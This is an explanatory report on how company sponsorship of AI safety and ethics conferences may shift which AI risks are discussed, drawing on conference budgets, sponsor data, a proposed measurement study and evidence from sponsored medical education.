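# How industry sponsorship of AI safety conferences affects which risks are discussed

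## What conference sponsorship is and who pays for AI safety meetings

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay part of the cost of many conferences at which researchers discuss the harm AI might do. They usually do so as sponsors, giving money or services in return for recognition or other benefits. Foundations also sponsor conferences. Critics fear that company money shifts attention from risks that are awkward for the sponsors to risks they are comfortable discussing. Defenders reply that sponsors have no role in setting the programme, and that their money lets people attend who could not otherwise afford to.

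People in medicine have argued about industry sponsorship for much longer. Practising doctors take continuing medical education (CME), the courses and meetings that keep their knowledge, and often their licences, current. Drug companies pay for some of it, and company funding for accredited education is called commercial support. In *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, Wang (2026) reviewed earlier research on the ill effects of conference sponsorship and found mostly qualitative work and case studies of particular sponsors, mainly from medicine and public health.

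Conferences are unusually important in computer science because researchers often prefer them as the main place to publish. In most other sciences, researchers present work at a conference and later publish it in a journal. Computer scientists submit full papers to the conference, reviewers select some of them, and the accepted papers appear in the proceedings. The people who select the papers therefore decide much of what enters the field's permanent record. Employers also attend because they want to hire the presenters.

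### What a sponsor buys

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, runs the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before.

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* sets out five price tiers. For $10,000, a sponsor gets thanks from the stage at the opening and closing sessions, a small logo on the website and one free registration. For $20,000, it gets a larger logo and two free registrations. The $30,000 tier adds access to a database of attendees who have agreed to share their contact details. The top tier, at $75,000, includes eight registrations and signs in the venue. No tier includes a place in the programme, and all the money goes into a pooled fund that no sponsor can earmark.

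Other conferences sell more. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* lists four levels, from $5,000 to $30,000, for a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS, the field's big general conferences, sell exhibition space along with recognition, as does MLSys, a smaller conference on machine learning systems.

| Conference | Tier and price | Free registrations | Attendee contacts | Space, sessions and prizes |
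|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, current policy | Top tier, $75,000 | 8 | Opt-in database | Signs in the venue |
| AIES 2026 | Platinum, $30,000 | Some, more at higher tiers | None listed | A table; possible sponsorship of a reception or best paper award |
| ICML 2026 | Platinum, $80,000 | 16 | Recruitment database | Booth, interview room, right to apply for a sponsor session |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Diamond, $90,000 | 16 | Opt-in recruiting database with CVs | Booth, interview room, right to apply for a sponsor session |
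| MLSys 2026 | Diamond, $25,000 | 12 | Opt-in recruiting database with CVs | Kiosk; chance to sponsor the best student paper award |

Sponsor sessions are less worrying than they sound, because they advertise the company and its jobs and have little to do with AI risk, though they take up some of the audience's time. At the NeurIPS Expo, Diamond and Platinum exhibitors can give a talk, panel, workshop or demonstration. In July 2025, ICML's *SPONSOR EXPO* included an hour on two language-model tools at Amazon Pharmacy, one of which had cut customers' contacts with human support staff by 11%. The booth talks listed in Amazon Science's *ICML 2026* include one on sales recommendations and another on choosing fulfilment centres.

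Recruitment seems to be the usual motive for sponsorship. *SPONSORSHIP OPPORTUNITIES*, written for IJCAI-ECAI, a large general AI conference held in Bremen in 2026, promises "brand awareness in the high-tech labour market". But large sponsors can receive many benefits. In *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Klaudia Jaźwińska (2022) counted 34 separate benefits for a company that gave $50,000 or more to CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, in 2021.

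One sponsor benefit relates more directly to influence. EAAMO's *become a sponsor*, for a 2026 conference on equity and access in algorithms, lists among its reasons to sponsor the chance to "identify or propose topics" that will shape new technology. The organisers thought this offer would appeal, but it is marketing copy and not evidence that any sponsor proposed a topic or that the organisers took one up.

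### FAccT's 2022 budget

Sponsorship matters more if a conference cannot do without it, and conferences seldom publish enough to settle that. FAccT is an exception, thanks to a dispute. After members sent its leadership a letter of concern, the Executive Committee commissioned a review and asked the reviewers to take seriously the idea of seeking money from foundations only. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, printed the accounts for 2022. (Solon Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review states openly that this gave him a conflict of interest.)

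The conference took in $775,000 that year and spent $786,500. Of the income, $365,000 came from sponsors, $187,000 from registration fees, and the remaining $223,000 from a special ACM fund.

There were ten sponsors. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each. Together they supplied 82% of the sponsorship. The Sloan Foundation gave $20,000, the MacArthur Foundation, Naver, LG and Twitter gave $10,000 each, and Microsoft gave $5,000. Companies supplied $260,000, or 71% of the sponsorship.

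Company sponsorship was about a third of FAccT's total income in 2022, so the 71% is not a share of the whole budget. But the ACM money was a one-time gift. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, companies' share of income would have been 47%.

Without sponsors, the conference's fees would have fallen $149,500 short of its essential costs, based on a corrected version of Barocas and Hildebrandt's figures. They put the essential costs at $386,500 and the shortfall at nearly $200,000, but the essentials they name add up to only $336,500 in their own expense table: the venue ($96,500), streaming ($40,000), the online platform ($35,000), event management ($55,000) and ACM's fee ($110,000). The extra $50,000 equals the line for invited speakers, which they class as desirable but inessential, so they probably included it by accident.

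The ACM gift was large enough to cover that shortfall. A bare version of FAccT 2022 could have gone ahead without sponsors, though the same plan would have failed a year later without new money. The bare version would have lacked catering, $190,000 in travel support and accessibility grants, and $80,000 for a diversity scholars programme and a community keynote. Barocas and Hildebrandt say sponsorship helps students, members of civil society and scholars from poorer universities and countries attend, and some of them are presumably among the sponsors' sharper critics. Anyone estimating how sponsorship affects the discussion has to compare the sponsored conference with one that these people could not attend.

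FAccT, the conference most concerned with the conduct of technology companies, may depend on industry money more than most. In a reader's comment beneath Jaźwińska's article, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich wrote that every conference he had been involved with covered its core costs from registration fees, and that organisers generally spent industry money on things they could scale back or lose, such as student travel grants. That may well be true of the conferences he knew, but FAccT's fees in 2022 covered only 56% of the corrected total for essentials.

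### Sponsors across computer science

In the first widely cited count of conference sponsors, Jaźwińska checked the websites of 25 leading computer science conferences for 2019 to 2021. The ten sponsors that backed the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. None of the ten was a non-profit organisation or a government science agency. The US National Science Foundation ranked lower, supporting five conferences, typically with gifts of $15,000 to $25,000.

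Adding up the sponsorship money was nearly impossible. Some conferences published only their sponsors' names. Others published sponsorship tiers whose value changed from year to year or covered a wide range. For example, a Platinum sponsor of the 2021 database conference SIGMOD/PODS might have given $16,000 or nearly twice that.

Wang, who works at Dalian University of Technology in China, studied a much larger sample of 2,670 meetings from 172 highly ranked academic conferences between 2000 and 2024. Wang collected the sponsors by hand from websites and printed proceedings, left out non-profits and firms that only rented exhibition space, and credited a subsidiary's sponsorship to its parent when both appeared together. Wang found 19,124 sponsorship links between 168 conferences and 3,474 companies, an average of about seven company sponsors per meeting.

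Sponsorship is unevenly distributed among conferences, and even more so among companies. Fewer than 20% of the companies account for 80% of the links. Wang also reports the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one party has everything. It is 0.76 for companies and 0.49 for conferences. The 2017 meeting of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, had over 100 company sponsors, the most in the data.

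Sponsorship also grew unevenly. The share of conferences with any company sponsor rose from under 50% to over 70% between about 2005 and 2009, and the number of different sponsoring companies almost doubled between about 2015 and 2019. Sponsorship dipped moderately after 2020, which Wang tentatively links to the pandemic and the move online. In computer vision and machine learning, it grew enormously between 2015 and 2024. In theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently, the number of sponsors per conference did not grow significantly over 25 years, and the variety of sponsors fell markedly.

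The difference between machine learning and theory does not prove that company money steers research. Wang writes that sponsorship typically arises when a conference's topics already match a company's interests, in which case the topics attract the money. Money could also be influencing topics at the same time, and a count of links cannot separate the two effects.

A more basic limit is that the study counts links without weighting them by dollar amount, so Microsoft's $5,000 to FAccT in 2022 would count the same as Amazon's $75,000. Records from before 2005 are also extremely hard to find, so some of the early growth may reflect better record-keeping. None of the study's twelve fields is AI safety or AI ethics, so it describes the world in which safety researchers publish, but information on their own meetings has to come from other sources.

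### Who pays for which AI safety meeting

Researchers discuss AI risk at several kinds of meeting, and the money behind them differs a great deal.

Company sponsorship is heaviest at the large technical conferences, where safety papers are among thousands presented. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, lists Bloomberg, Capital One and Alibaba Cloud as its top sponsors for 2026, with Meta, Oracle, Apple and Baidu in the tier below. The Chen Institute is the only obvious philanthropic sponsor on the list. EMNLP 2026, another conference in the same field, lists Bloomberg and Google at the top of its *Sponsors* page. At ICML 2026, the cloud-computing firm HPC-AI was a Diamond sponsor. Many of these companies are banks, translation firms and sellers of computing power with no obvious stake in how people talk about AI risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the ACL or EMNLP list.

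At meetings this large, a sponsorship amounts to little money per attendee. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people attending in person, so an $80,000 Platinum sponsorship came to less than $4 per person.

FAccT is much smaller and closer to the subject. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists nine supporters for that year's conference. Seven were companies (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok), including several of the leading AI developers. The other two were the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and a body called Trustworthy Data Science & Security. ACM expected more than 500 people in Athens, so a $75,000 sponsorship would be worth up to $150 per attendee, and losing it would hurt the conference's finances.

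Company sponsorship is scarcer at meetings devoted specifically to AI safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Attendance was free and by invitation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's Paris headquarters, as Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported. The association's best-documented backer is the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and has firm views about which of them matter most. The institute's July 2026 notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, records a recommended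 grant of $1,950,000 for general support, more than five times what all of FAccT's sponsors gave in 2022. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because general support can pay for staff and policy work as well as conferences.

The Alignment Workshops are a series on how to keep powerful AI systems doing what people intend. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that organises them, announced its funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main funders include three philanthropic organisations: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another funder, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, so some company money may reach FAR.AI indirectly. The $30 million is for the whole organisation, and a large part of it goes to research.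 FAR.AI also planned to increase the workshops from two a year to three.

The Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS) was a free one-day event in Oxford in May 2026, with room for 300 people. Its partners were the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university institute, and Noeon Research, a small company. Its sponsor was MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers. Even small contributions can bring significant privileges. Noeon's staff included the moderator and one of the four panellists for the panel on AI safety, and TAIS reserved the right to give sponsors attendees' names and email addresses unless the attendees opted out. FAccT, whose sponsors are far richer, shares contact details only when attendees opt in.

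Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry, keep the donors on their boards, and invest their endowments in the companies a conference might want to avoid. Schmidt Sciences, a funder of both FAccT and FAR.AI, was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. A meeting without company sponsors can therefore still depend on a few rich donors with opinions about AI, although a foundation grant is not the same as sponsorship from Google.

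Governments convene the third sort of meeting. Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted later summits in the series. Government hosts may still give companies a large role. The Irish government's *International AI Summit*, a separate event in Dublin in October 2026, advertised exhibitors and speakers from Qualcomm and Intel. Its theme was Europe's competitiveness, and its programme presented "trustworthy AI governance" as a competitive advantage. The ministry that convened it was responsible for enterprise, so no sponsor needed to push the agenda towards business.

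The claim that AI companies shape the safety debate by sponsoring its conferences is therefore far more plausible for FAccT than for IASEAI or the Alignment Workshops. AI developers are prominent among FAccT's funders, and much of the research there concerns discrimination, surveillance and the accountability of companies like them. At IASEAI and the Alignment Workshops, the worry is more often that people will lose control of very capable systems. The two kinds of meeting differ in their founders and audiences as well as their funding, so simply comparing their programmes would show little about the effect of sponsorship.

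Companies can also take part in a meeting without funding it. The public page for the March 2026 *London Alignment Workshop* lists no sponsors, but one of the four programme committee members was a Google DeepMind scientist, and two of the six speakers on the page were also from the company.

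## What it means for sponsorship to shift an agenda, and how to measure it

Sponsorship shifts an agenda when the funding changes the share of attention each topic gets. A Google DeepMind scientist on a programme committee may well affect what a workshop discusses, but that influence doesn't count as sponsorship if the company gave the workshop no money. To show that a shift has happened, a researcher has to sort the programme into topics, measure the attention each topic received, and compare the result with the programme that would have existed without the sponsor, or the best available stand-in for it.

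The topics that matter most at a conference on AI risk are risk framings, which describe what the danger is, who causes it and what kind of remedy it needs. Suppose two speakers discuss a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. One presents this as a flaw that better training would remove, and the other argues that the developer should pay for the harm. Both talks would appear under medical chatbots in a subject index, but a sponsor that sells chatbots would probably prefer the talk about training.

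Content bias occurs when a single talk or paper presents its evidence in a way that favours the sponsor. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes a "funding effect", in which sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions the sponsor likes whatever the quality of their methods, and treats changes in research agendas as a separate problem. An agenda can shift without any content bias. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse how companies fund and share research that is accurate and often of high quality but still misleads people on important matters. Checking such studies one by one might reveal no errors.

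A conflict of interest is a circumstance that might sway someone's judgement, such as a job with a sponsor, whether or not it does. In their 2023 review, Barocas and Hildebrandt counted 18 people with ties to frequent sponsors among the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee. Those ties are a good reason to check the committee's decisions, but they are not evidence that the programme changed. A correlation between sponsors and topics is not evidence of a change either, since the topics may have attracted the sponsors.

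### A worked example

Suppose a conference has 100 talks, of which 60 treat AI risk as a technical fault and 40 treat it as a problem of corporate conduct. A sponsor pays for 20 more talks on technical faults, all of them honest and competent. Technical faults are now the subject of 80 out of 120 talks, so their share has risen from 60% to 67%, although nobody cancelled or altered a talk on corporate conduct.

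Total variation distance measures the change as a single number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in each topic's share, which here is half of 0.067 + 0.067, or 0.067. The sum is halved because any share that one topic gains, another loses. The distance ranges from 0, for programmes with identical shares, to 1, for programmes with no topic in common. In this case, the organisers would have to switch 6.7% of the talks, or 8 out of 120, to restore the original balance.

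Most conferences have a limited number of slots, so sponsored talks replace other talks, which makes the effect larger. If the 20 sponsored talks replaced 20 of the original 100, taken proportionally from both framings, the split would be 68 to 32 and the distance 0.08. If they replaced only talks on corporate conduct, the split would be 80 to 20 and the distance 0.20.

The distance measures how much an agenda changed, but not whether it got worse. A sponsor might, for example, pay for talks on a risk that the field had wrongly neglected. Chance alone also produces some distance. Two programmes of 100 talks drawn at random from the same 60/40 pool would differ by about 0.055 on average, so a distance of 0.067 at one conference in one year would be weak evidence of a real shift.

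### How money can reach the programme

Barocas and Hildebrandt listed six risks of sponsorship, and they thought that all six applied to foundations as well as companies.

| Risk in FAccT's review | How it arises | Bearing on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting the research agenda | The sponsor's interests affect which questions researchers ask and how they conceive of problems | This is agenda shift itself |
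| Compromising research integrity | Researchers hold back unfavourable findings or promote favourable framings | Mainly content bias |
| Conferring legitimacy | The conference seems to endorse the sponsor | None directly; the sponsor's reputation gains |
| Dissuading participation | People stay away because attending looks like endorsement, or because they expect to feel unwelcome | The programme loses the topics they would have brought |
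| Steering career paths | Sponsors get a head start in recruitment | Recruits may later work on the sponsor's problems |
| Fostering vulnerability to coercion | A conference that depends on a sponsor finds its demands hard to refuse | The sponsor can press for changes to the programme |

A sponsor can also shift a field's agenda by choosing which conference to fund. In a hypothetical field with two conferences of 100 talks each, technical faults take up 80% of the talks at one and 20% at the other, or 50% overall. If a company sponsors only the technical conference, and it grows to 150 talks with the same mix, the overall share rises to 56%, though neither set of organisers has done anything improper. Anyone who studied the two conferences separately would miss the shift. The concentration of sponsors that Wang found in some fields of computer science fits this account but does not prove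 it. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of what alcohol researchers think, quotes one who complained that industry pays only for certain kinds of issue. The review warns that such statements are views, not empirical findings.

Sponsors can shape an agenda more directly by paying for sessions and travel. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) analyses five email exchanges between a Coca-Cola vice-president, Rhona Applebaum, and public health researchers. In one, the chairman of the 2014 congress wrote that he and Applebaum had decided to hold a 90-minute session on a Coca-Cola-sponsored study of childhood obesity "as part of our sponsorship agreement". Applebaum replied that the company would help with the travel. She also suggested subjects for the researchers' abstracts, emphasising exercise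 and individual behaviour. Yet in a 2012 memo the company had claimed "no involvement in the deliberations about the agenda". According to *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* (Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues, 2023), a $100,000 donation brought the company two panels at the 2012 congress. Applebaum told researchers that Coca-Cola had played no part in designing them "other than suggesting a topic area".

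These emails are strong evidence that money bought stage time. They are much weaker evidence of how much it shifted the agenda, because a congress on physical activity would have been mostly about exercise even without Coca-Cola.

Organisers may also censor a programme without being asked, to avoid offending sponsors. In *AI for good, with caveats*, Goudarzi (2025) interviewed Abeba Birhane, a researcher on AI accountability, about her keynote at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva. About two hours before the talk, organisers told her to change her slides. She removed references to Gaza and a slide that accused Meta of illegally torrenting data. She refused to remove a slide that opposed the use of AI for war crimes and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco, and she was eventually able to show it. On the podcast *Computer Says Maybe*, Birhane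 said the logos belonged to the summit's sponsors.

Birhane does not mention any demand from a sponsor. The organisers of a UN event had diplomatic reasons to avoid the subject of Gaza, and they may also have feared legal complaints from the companies. Still, she says they would have accepted the slide if she had added hundreds of other logos, so they objected at least partly to singling out particular firms. This case became public because she had already arrived and was willing to talk about it. If organisers decide not to invite a critic, outsiders will usually find no evidence of that decision.

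Recruitment works more slowly. Sponsors often get attendees' contact details, and the people they hire may go on to study what the company wants studied. In his comment beneath Jaźwińska's CITP article, Thomas Dietterich suggested the reverse might be happening, because companies have hired so many professors that academically minded people may be setting the agenda in corporate laboratories. He saw no evidence that companies controlled research, and he said academics and companies share many priorities, such as making systems more robust and easier to explain. He thought the contentious topics were those about power and society, where he wanted academic research to counterbalance industry. If he is right, a study of agenda shift should focus on those topics. Another commenter noted that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring conferences, so even if recruitment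 has a large effect, sponsorship might account for little of it.

Finally, sponsorship may lead some people to stay away. *Funding Matters*, a public statement against the data-analysis company Palantir's sponsorship of the Amsterdam Privacy Conference, argued that the sponsorship harmed the conference's ability to nurture public debate. If a sponsor's critics boycott a meeting, their absence moves the programme towards the sponsor's preferences. Travel grants that bring in critics have the opposite effect, so the net shift could be in either direction.

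### Industrial selection

Funding can mislead a whole field without corrupting a single researcher. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and illustrates it with a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method, and those researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels.

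A conference played a part in this. Manufacturers convened researchers to discuss how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair the meeting. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had favoured the quick method before he worked with industry, so industry money was not what led him to that view.

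Holman and Bruner argue that this can happen whenever researchers start out with different methods, the field rewards productivity, and companies can choose whom to fund. They tested the idea in a simulation of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%, but each researcher's method has its own bias, so the drug looks better to some of them than it really is. The simulation then repeats these steps:

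1. Researchers run trials of whichever option they currently think is better.
2. They revise their beliefs in the light of their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
3. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying any one researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials.
4. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough.

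The extra trials give the company's favourites more weight in the evidence and more students. Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, and the company pays two of them to run 100 more each. Those two are 10% of the field but run 350 of its 1,700 trials, so a newcomer has a 21% chance of learning from one of them.

Even modest company funding made the simulated researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced their chances further. The company had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it then had nobody to favour. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers also reduced the chances of settling on the better option, since company money had helped make those researchers productive. A public funder that ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity did much better.

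The company in the simulation knows exactly how each researcher's method is biased, which no real sponsor does. That may not matter much, because simulated companies that have to learn by trial and error can also push a field towards the wrong answer. A more serious difference is that the drug question has a right answer, whereas nobody knows what share of a conference each AI risk deserves. The model therefore cannot show that a particular programme is wrong. The model also deals with research grants, whereas a sponsor that pays into a pooled fund cannot choose individual speakers to support. The sponsor can still choose which conferences to support, and those conferences may differ in much the same way as the cardiologists did.

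### A study that could detect a shift

Asking researchers whether sponsors influence them would not be enough. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, 2021) points out that people may be unaware of outside influences on what they study. The study measured the agenda from publications, using the most frequent terms in 95,415 articles from 30 leading medical and biological journals. Cancer accounted for 15% of those terms, while the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics accounted for only 1%.

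Such figures describe an agenda but do not explain it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises a study with the same limitation. The study found that 40% of the food-industry projects it examined concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Showing what the companies' money changed would also require the percentages for similar projects without that money.

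A study of AI conferences could start with a coding scheme based on the definition of a risk framing. Coders would answer each question in the scheme separately, since a paper can blame the developer and still propose a purely technical remedy.

| Question about each paper | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Discrimination; surveillance; malicious use; accidents; loss of control; concentration of power |
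| Who or what causes it? | The developer; the organisation using the system; a malicious user; the AI system itself; nobody named |
| What remedy does it need? | A technical fix; voluntary company policy; law or liability; a limit on building or using the system; none proposed |

Researchers should publish the coding scheme before they see the results, or they could keep redrawing the categories until a shift appeared. They should also remove names, employers, funding statements, dates and conference names from every paper, so that coders cannot guess which papers came from a sponsored conference.

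At least two people should code each paper independently. Their raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each put 60% of papers in one category and 40% in another, they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

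To estimate a sponsor's effect on a conference's agenda, it is better to compare the conference with similar ones whose funding did not change than only with its own past. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the sponsor with every change in the field, including those that followed a new law or a famous accident. Suppose that papers on corporate conduct fall from 20% to 12% of the programme after a conference gains a large sponsor, while at the comparison conferences they fall from 20% to 17%. The estimated effect of the sponsorship is then a fall of 5 percentage points, which is the 8-point fall at the sponsored conference minus the 3-point fall at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all the conferences would have followed the same trend without the new sponsor. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, though that would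 not prove the assumption for later ones.

Sponsors do not choose conferences at random, so the most useful cases are those in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as a company-wide budget cut. FAccT refused money from Google and Meta in 2022, which might also serve as a natural experiment. Another approach is to find something that affects who attends but is otherwise unrelated to the topics discussed. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2025), a study of what companies learn at computer science conferences, used direct flights to predict which scientists would attend the same conference as a given company.

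The study would also have to separate sponsorship of the conference from company funding of the papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10% of the papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Those papers might have appeared regardless of who sponsored the conference. Comparing submissions, accepted papers and invited talks would help show where any change arose. If the submissions had changed, the authors would be the cause, whereas a change only in the invited talks would suggest that the organisers were responsible.

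All this takes a lot of papers. Suppose a topic has a 20% share in one group of papers and 12% in another. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of papers needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 326,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more careful formula gives 329, so about 330 is a fair target. Smaller shifts need far more: the change from 60% to 67% in the worked example would take over 800 talks per group.

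The estimate of 330 papers per group is optimistic. If coders misclassified one paper in ten, the shares of 20% and 12% would appear as 26% and 19.6%, and the number needed would double to about 670. Difference-in-differences compares four groups instead of two, which roughly doubles the number needed in each group again. Papers from the same meeting also resemble one another, so a thousand papers from two conferences are less informative than a thousand from twenty. Even with a conference of FAccT's size, researchers would have enough papers for a simple comparison only if the conference gave them access to its submissions or they pooled several years of proceedings.

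### Five ways to judge a safeguard

If a conference adopts a firewall (rules that bar sponsors from influencing its topics, speakers or selection of papers), the easiest outcome to check is whether the organisers followed those rules. Perceived bias is also fairly easy to measure, by asking attendees how much they trust the programme. But their trust can rise even if the programme stays the same, and they may then judge it less carefully.

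Reviewers who do not know the funding would judge content by rating whether individual talks present their evidence fairly. Measuring topic shares requires the kind of study described above. A firewall could pass both of the easy tests and improve the content of every talk without affecting topic shares across the field, because the sponsor could still choose to fund conferences whose programmes it already liked.

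The most important outcome is the decisions people make later. In medicine, these include what doctors prescribe after a sponsored course. For AI, they would include which risks researchers study, which safety measures companies adopt and which laws governments pass. These decisions are also the hardest outcome to trace to a conference, because a regulator who hears a talk there has usually read and heard much else by the time a law is drafted.

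## What company money did to the content of medical education and to prescribing

Researchers can trace decisions more easily in medicine than in most fields, because hospitals, pharmacies and insurers record what doctors prescribe. Several studies have tested whether doctors favour a sponsor's drug after attending a course the sponsor paid for. Far fewer have examined what the speakers say at those courses, and the main one dates from the 1980s.

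### Two courses on the same drugs

Bowman's *The Impact of Drug Company Funding* (1986) compared two courses on calcium channel blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. A different drug company sponsored each course, and the university that ran them had guidelines designed to prevent bias. Bowman recorded how often each course mentioned each drug and whether the effects mentioned were positive, negative or equivocal.

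The sponsor's drug received 31% of the mentions in one course and 60% in the other. Those shares are hard to interpret alone. The three main competing drugs were nifedipine, diltiazem and verapamil, so 31% is slightly less than an equal third, and a popular drug might get 60% of the mentions at a course with no sponsor. The tone of the mentions is better evidence. In both courses, the effects mentioned for the sponsor's drug were more likely to be positive than those for its rivals. The few direct comparisons also usually favoured the sponsor's drug.

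Both courses were sponsored, but they can be compared with each other. The preferred drug changed with the sponsor, which is good evidence of content bias in these two courses, because if one drug had simply been better, the speakers should have preferred it at both. The companies may have influenced the speakers, or the organisers may have picked speakers who already liked the sponsor's drug. Either way, the university's guidelines did not prevent the bias.

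### Prescribing six months later

*Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding* (Bowman and Pearle, 1988) surveyed 374 physicians who attended three courses, including the two that Bowman had already analysed. The third covered beta blockers, another class of blood-pressure drug. One company paid most of the cost of each course. The physicians reported their own prescribing just before the course and again six months later.

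A later review, *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010), lists the increase for each sponsor's drug. All three increases were statistically significant.

| Sponsor's drug | Increase in its share of new prescriptions | Questionnaires returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nifedipine | 5.6 percentage points | 73.0% before, 54.0% after |
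| Metoprolol | 12.4 percentage points | 49.4% before, 42.9% after |
| Diltiazem | 18.7 percentage points | 61.4% returned both |

The psychiatrist Daniel Carlat, a critic of industry-funded courses, defended this study in blog posts that began with *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* (2008). Carlat pointed out that nifedipine's share rose from 47.9% to 53.5% after the course its maker sponsored, but fell to 29.3% after the diltiazem course. Bowman and Pearle considered the drugs "basically similar", so medical merit is a poor explanation for the difference.

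The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to such studies in *Uncertain Diagnosis* on the grounds that physicians who attend promotional events may already want to change what they prescribe, and so might have changed it anyway. But a general wish for change would not explain why nifedipine gained after one course and lost after the other. For the objection to hold, physicians would have to have chosen their course by its sponsor, which is possible but seems less likely. Diltiazem gained a little even after the nifedipine course, so it was probably becoming more popular anyway, and its own course did not cause the full 18.7-point gain.

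Missing answers are a more serious problem. Only for the diltiazem course did Bowman and Pearle match each physician's two questionnaires. Suppose that everyone who answered after the nifedipine course had also answered before it, and that all of them wrote the same number of prescriptions. About 26% of the original group then dropped out. If the dropouts had been choosing nifedipine 32% of the time and everyone else 53.5% of the time, the share at the start would have been

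0.74 × 53.5% + 0.26 × 32% ≈ 47.9%,

and the share at the end would have been 53.5%, although no physician had changed anything. A gap that wide between the two groups is not especially likely, but a smaller one could still account for much of the increase. The diltiazem result is sturdier, though it too relies on physicians' own estimates and has no control group.

Even if the increases were real, the speakers may not have caused them. Bowman and Pearle suggested that the speakers may have favoured the sponsor's drug, but also that sales representatives may have approached participants during the course or after it, that the course may have been part of a larger campaign, or that participants may have felt grateful to the company. They also noted that speakers at the nifedipine course mentioned the sponsor's drug more often than its competitors. That was presumably the course where it received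 60% of the mentions, but the increase in prescribing there was the smallest of the three. Two courses are too few to show a pattern, but repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

### A trip to a resort and a talk at work

In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), Orlowski and Wateska studied a large hospital whose doctors had accepted all-expenses-paid trips to company symposia in popular holiday resorts. One symposium was about a new antibiotic and the other about a new heart drug. Both drugs were intravenous and suitable only for hospital patients, so Orlowski and Wateska could measure the hospital's use of them from pharmacy records instead of questionnaires. They tracked that use for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it.

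Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the heart drug rose from 34 to 87. Both changes differed significantly from the national trend at major medical centres and hospitals with more than 500 beds. Most of the doctors who went on the trips had believed such offers would not affect their prescribing.

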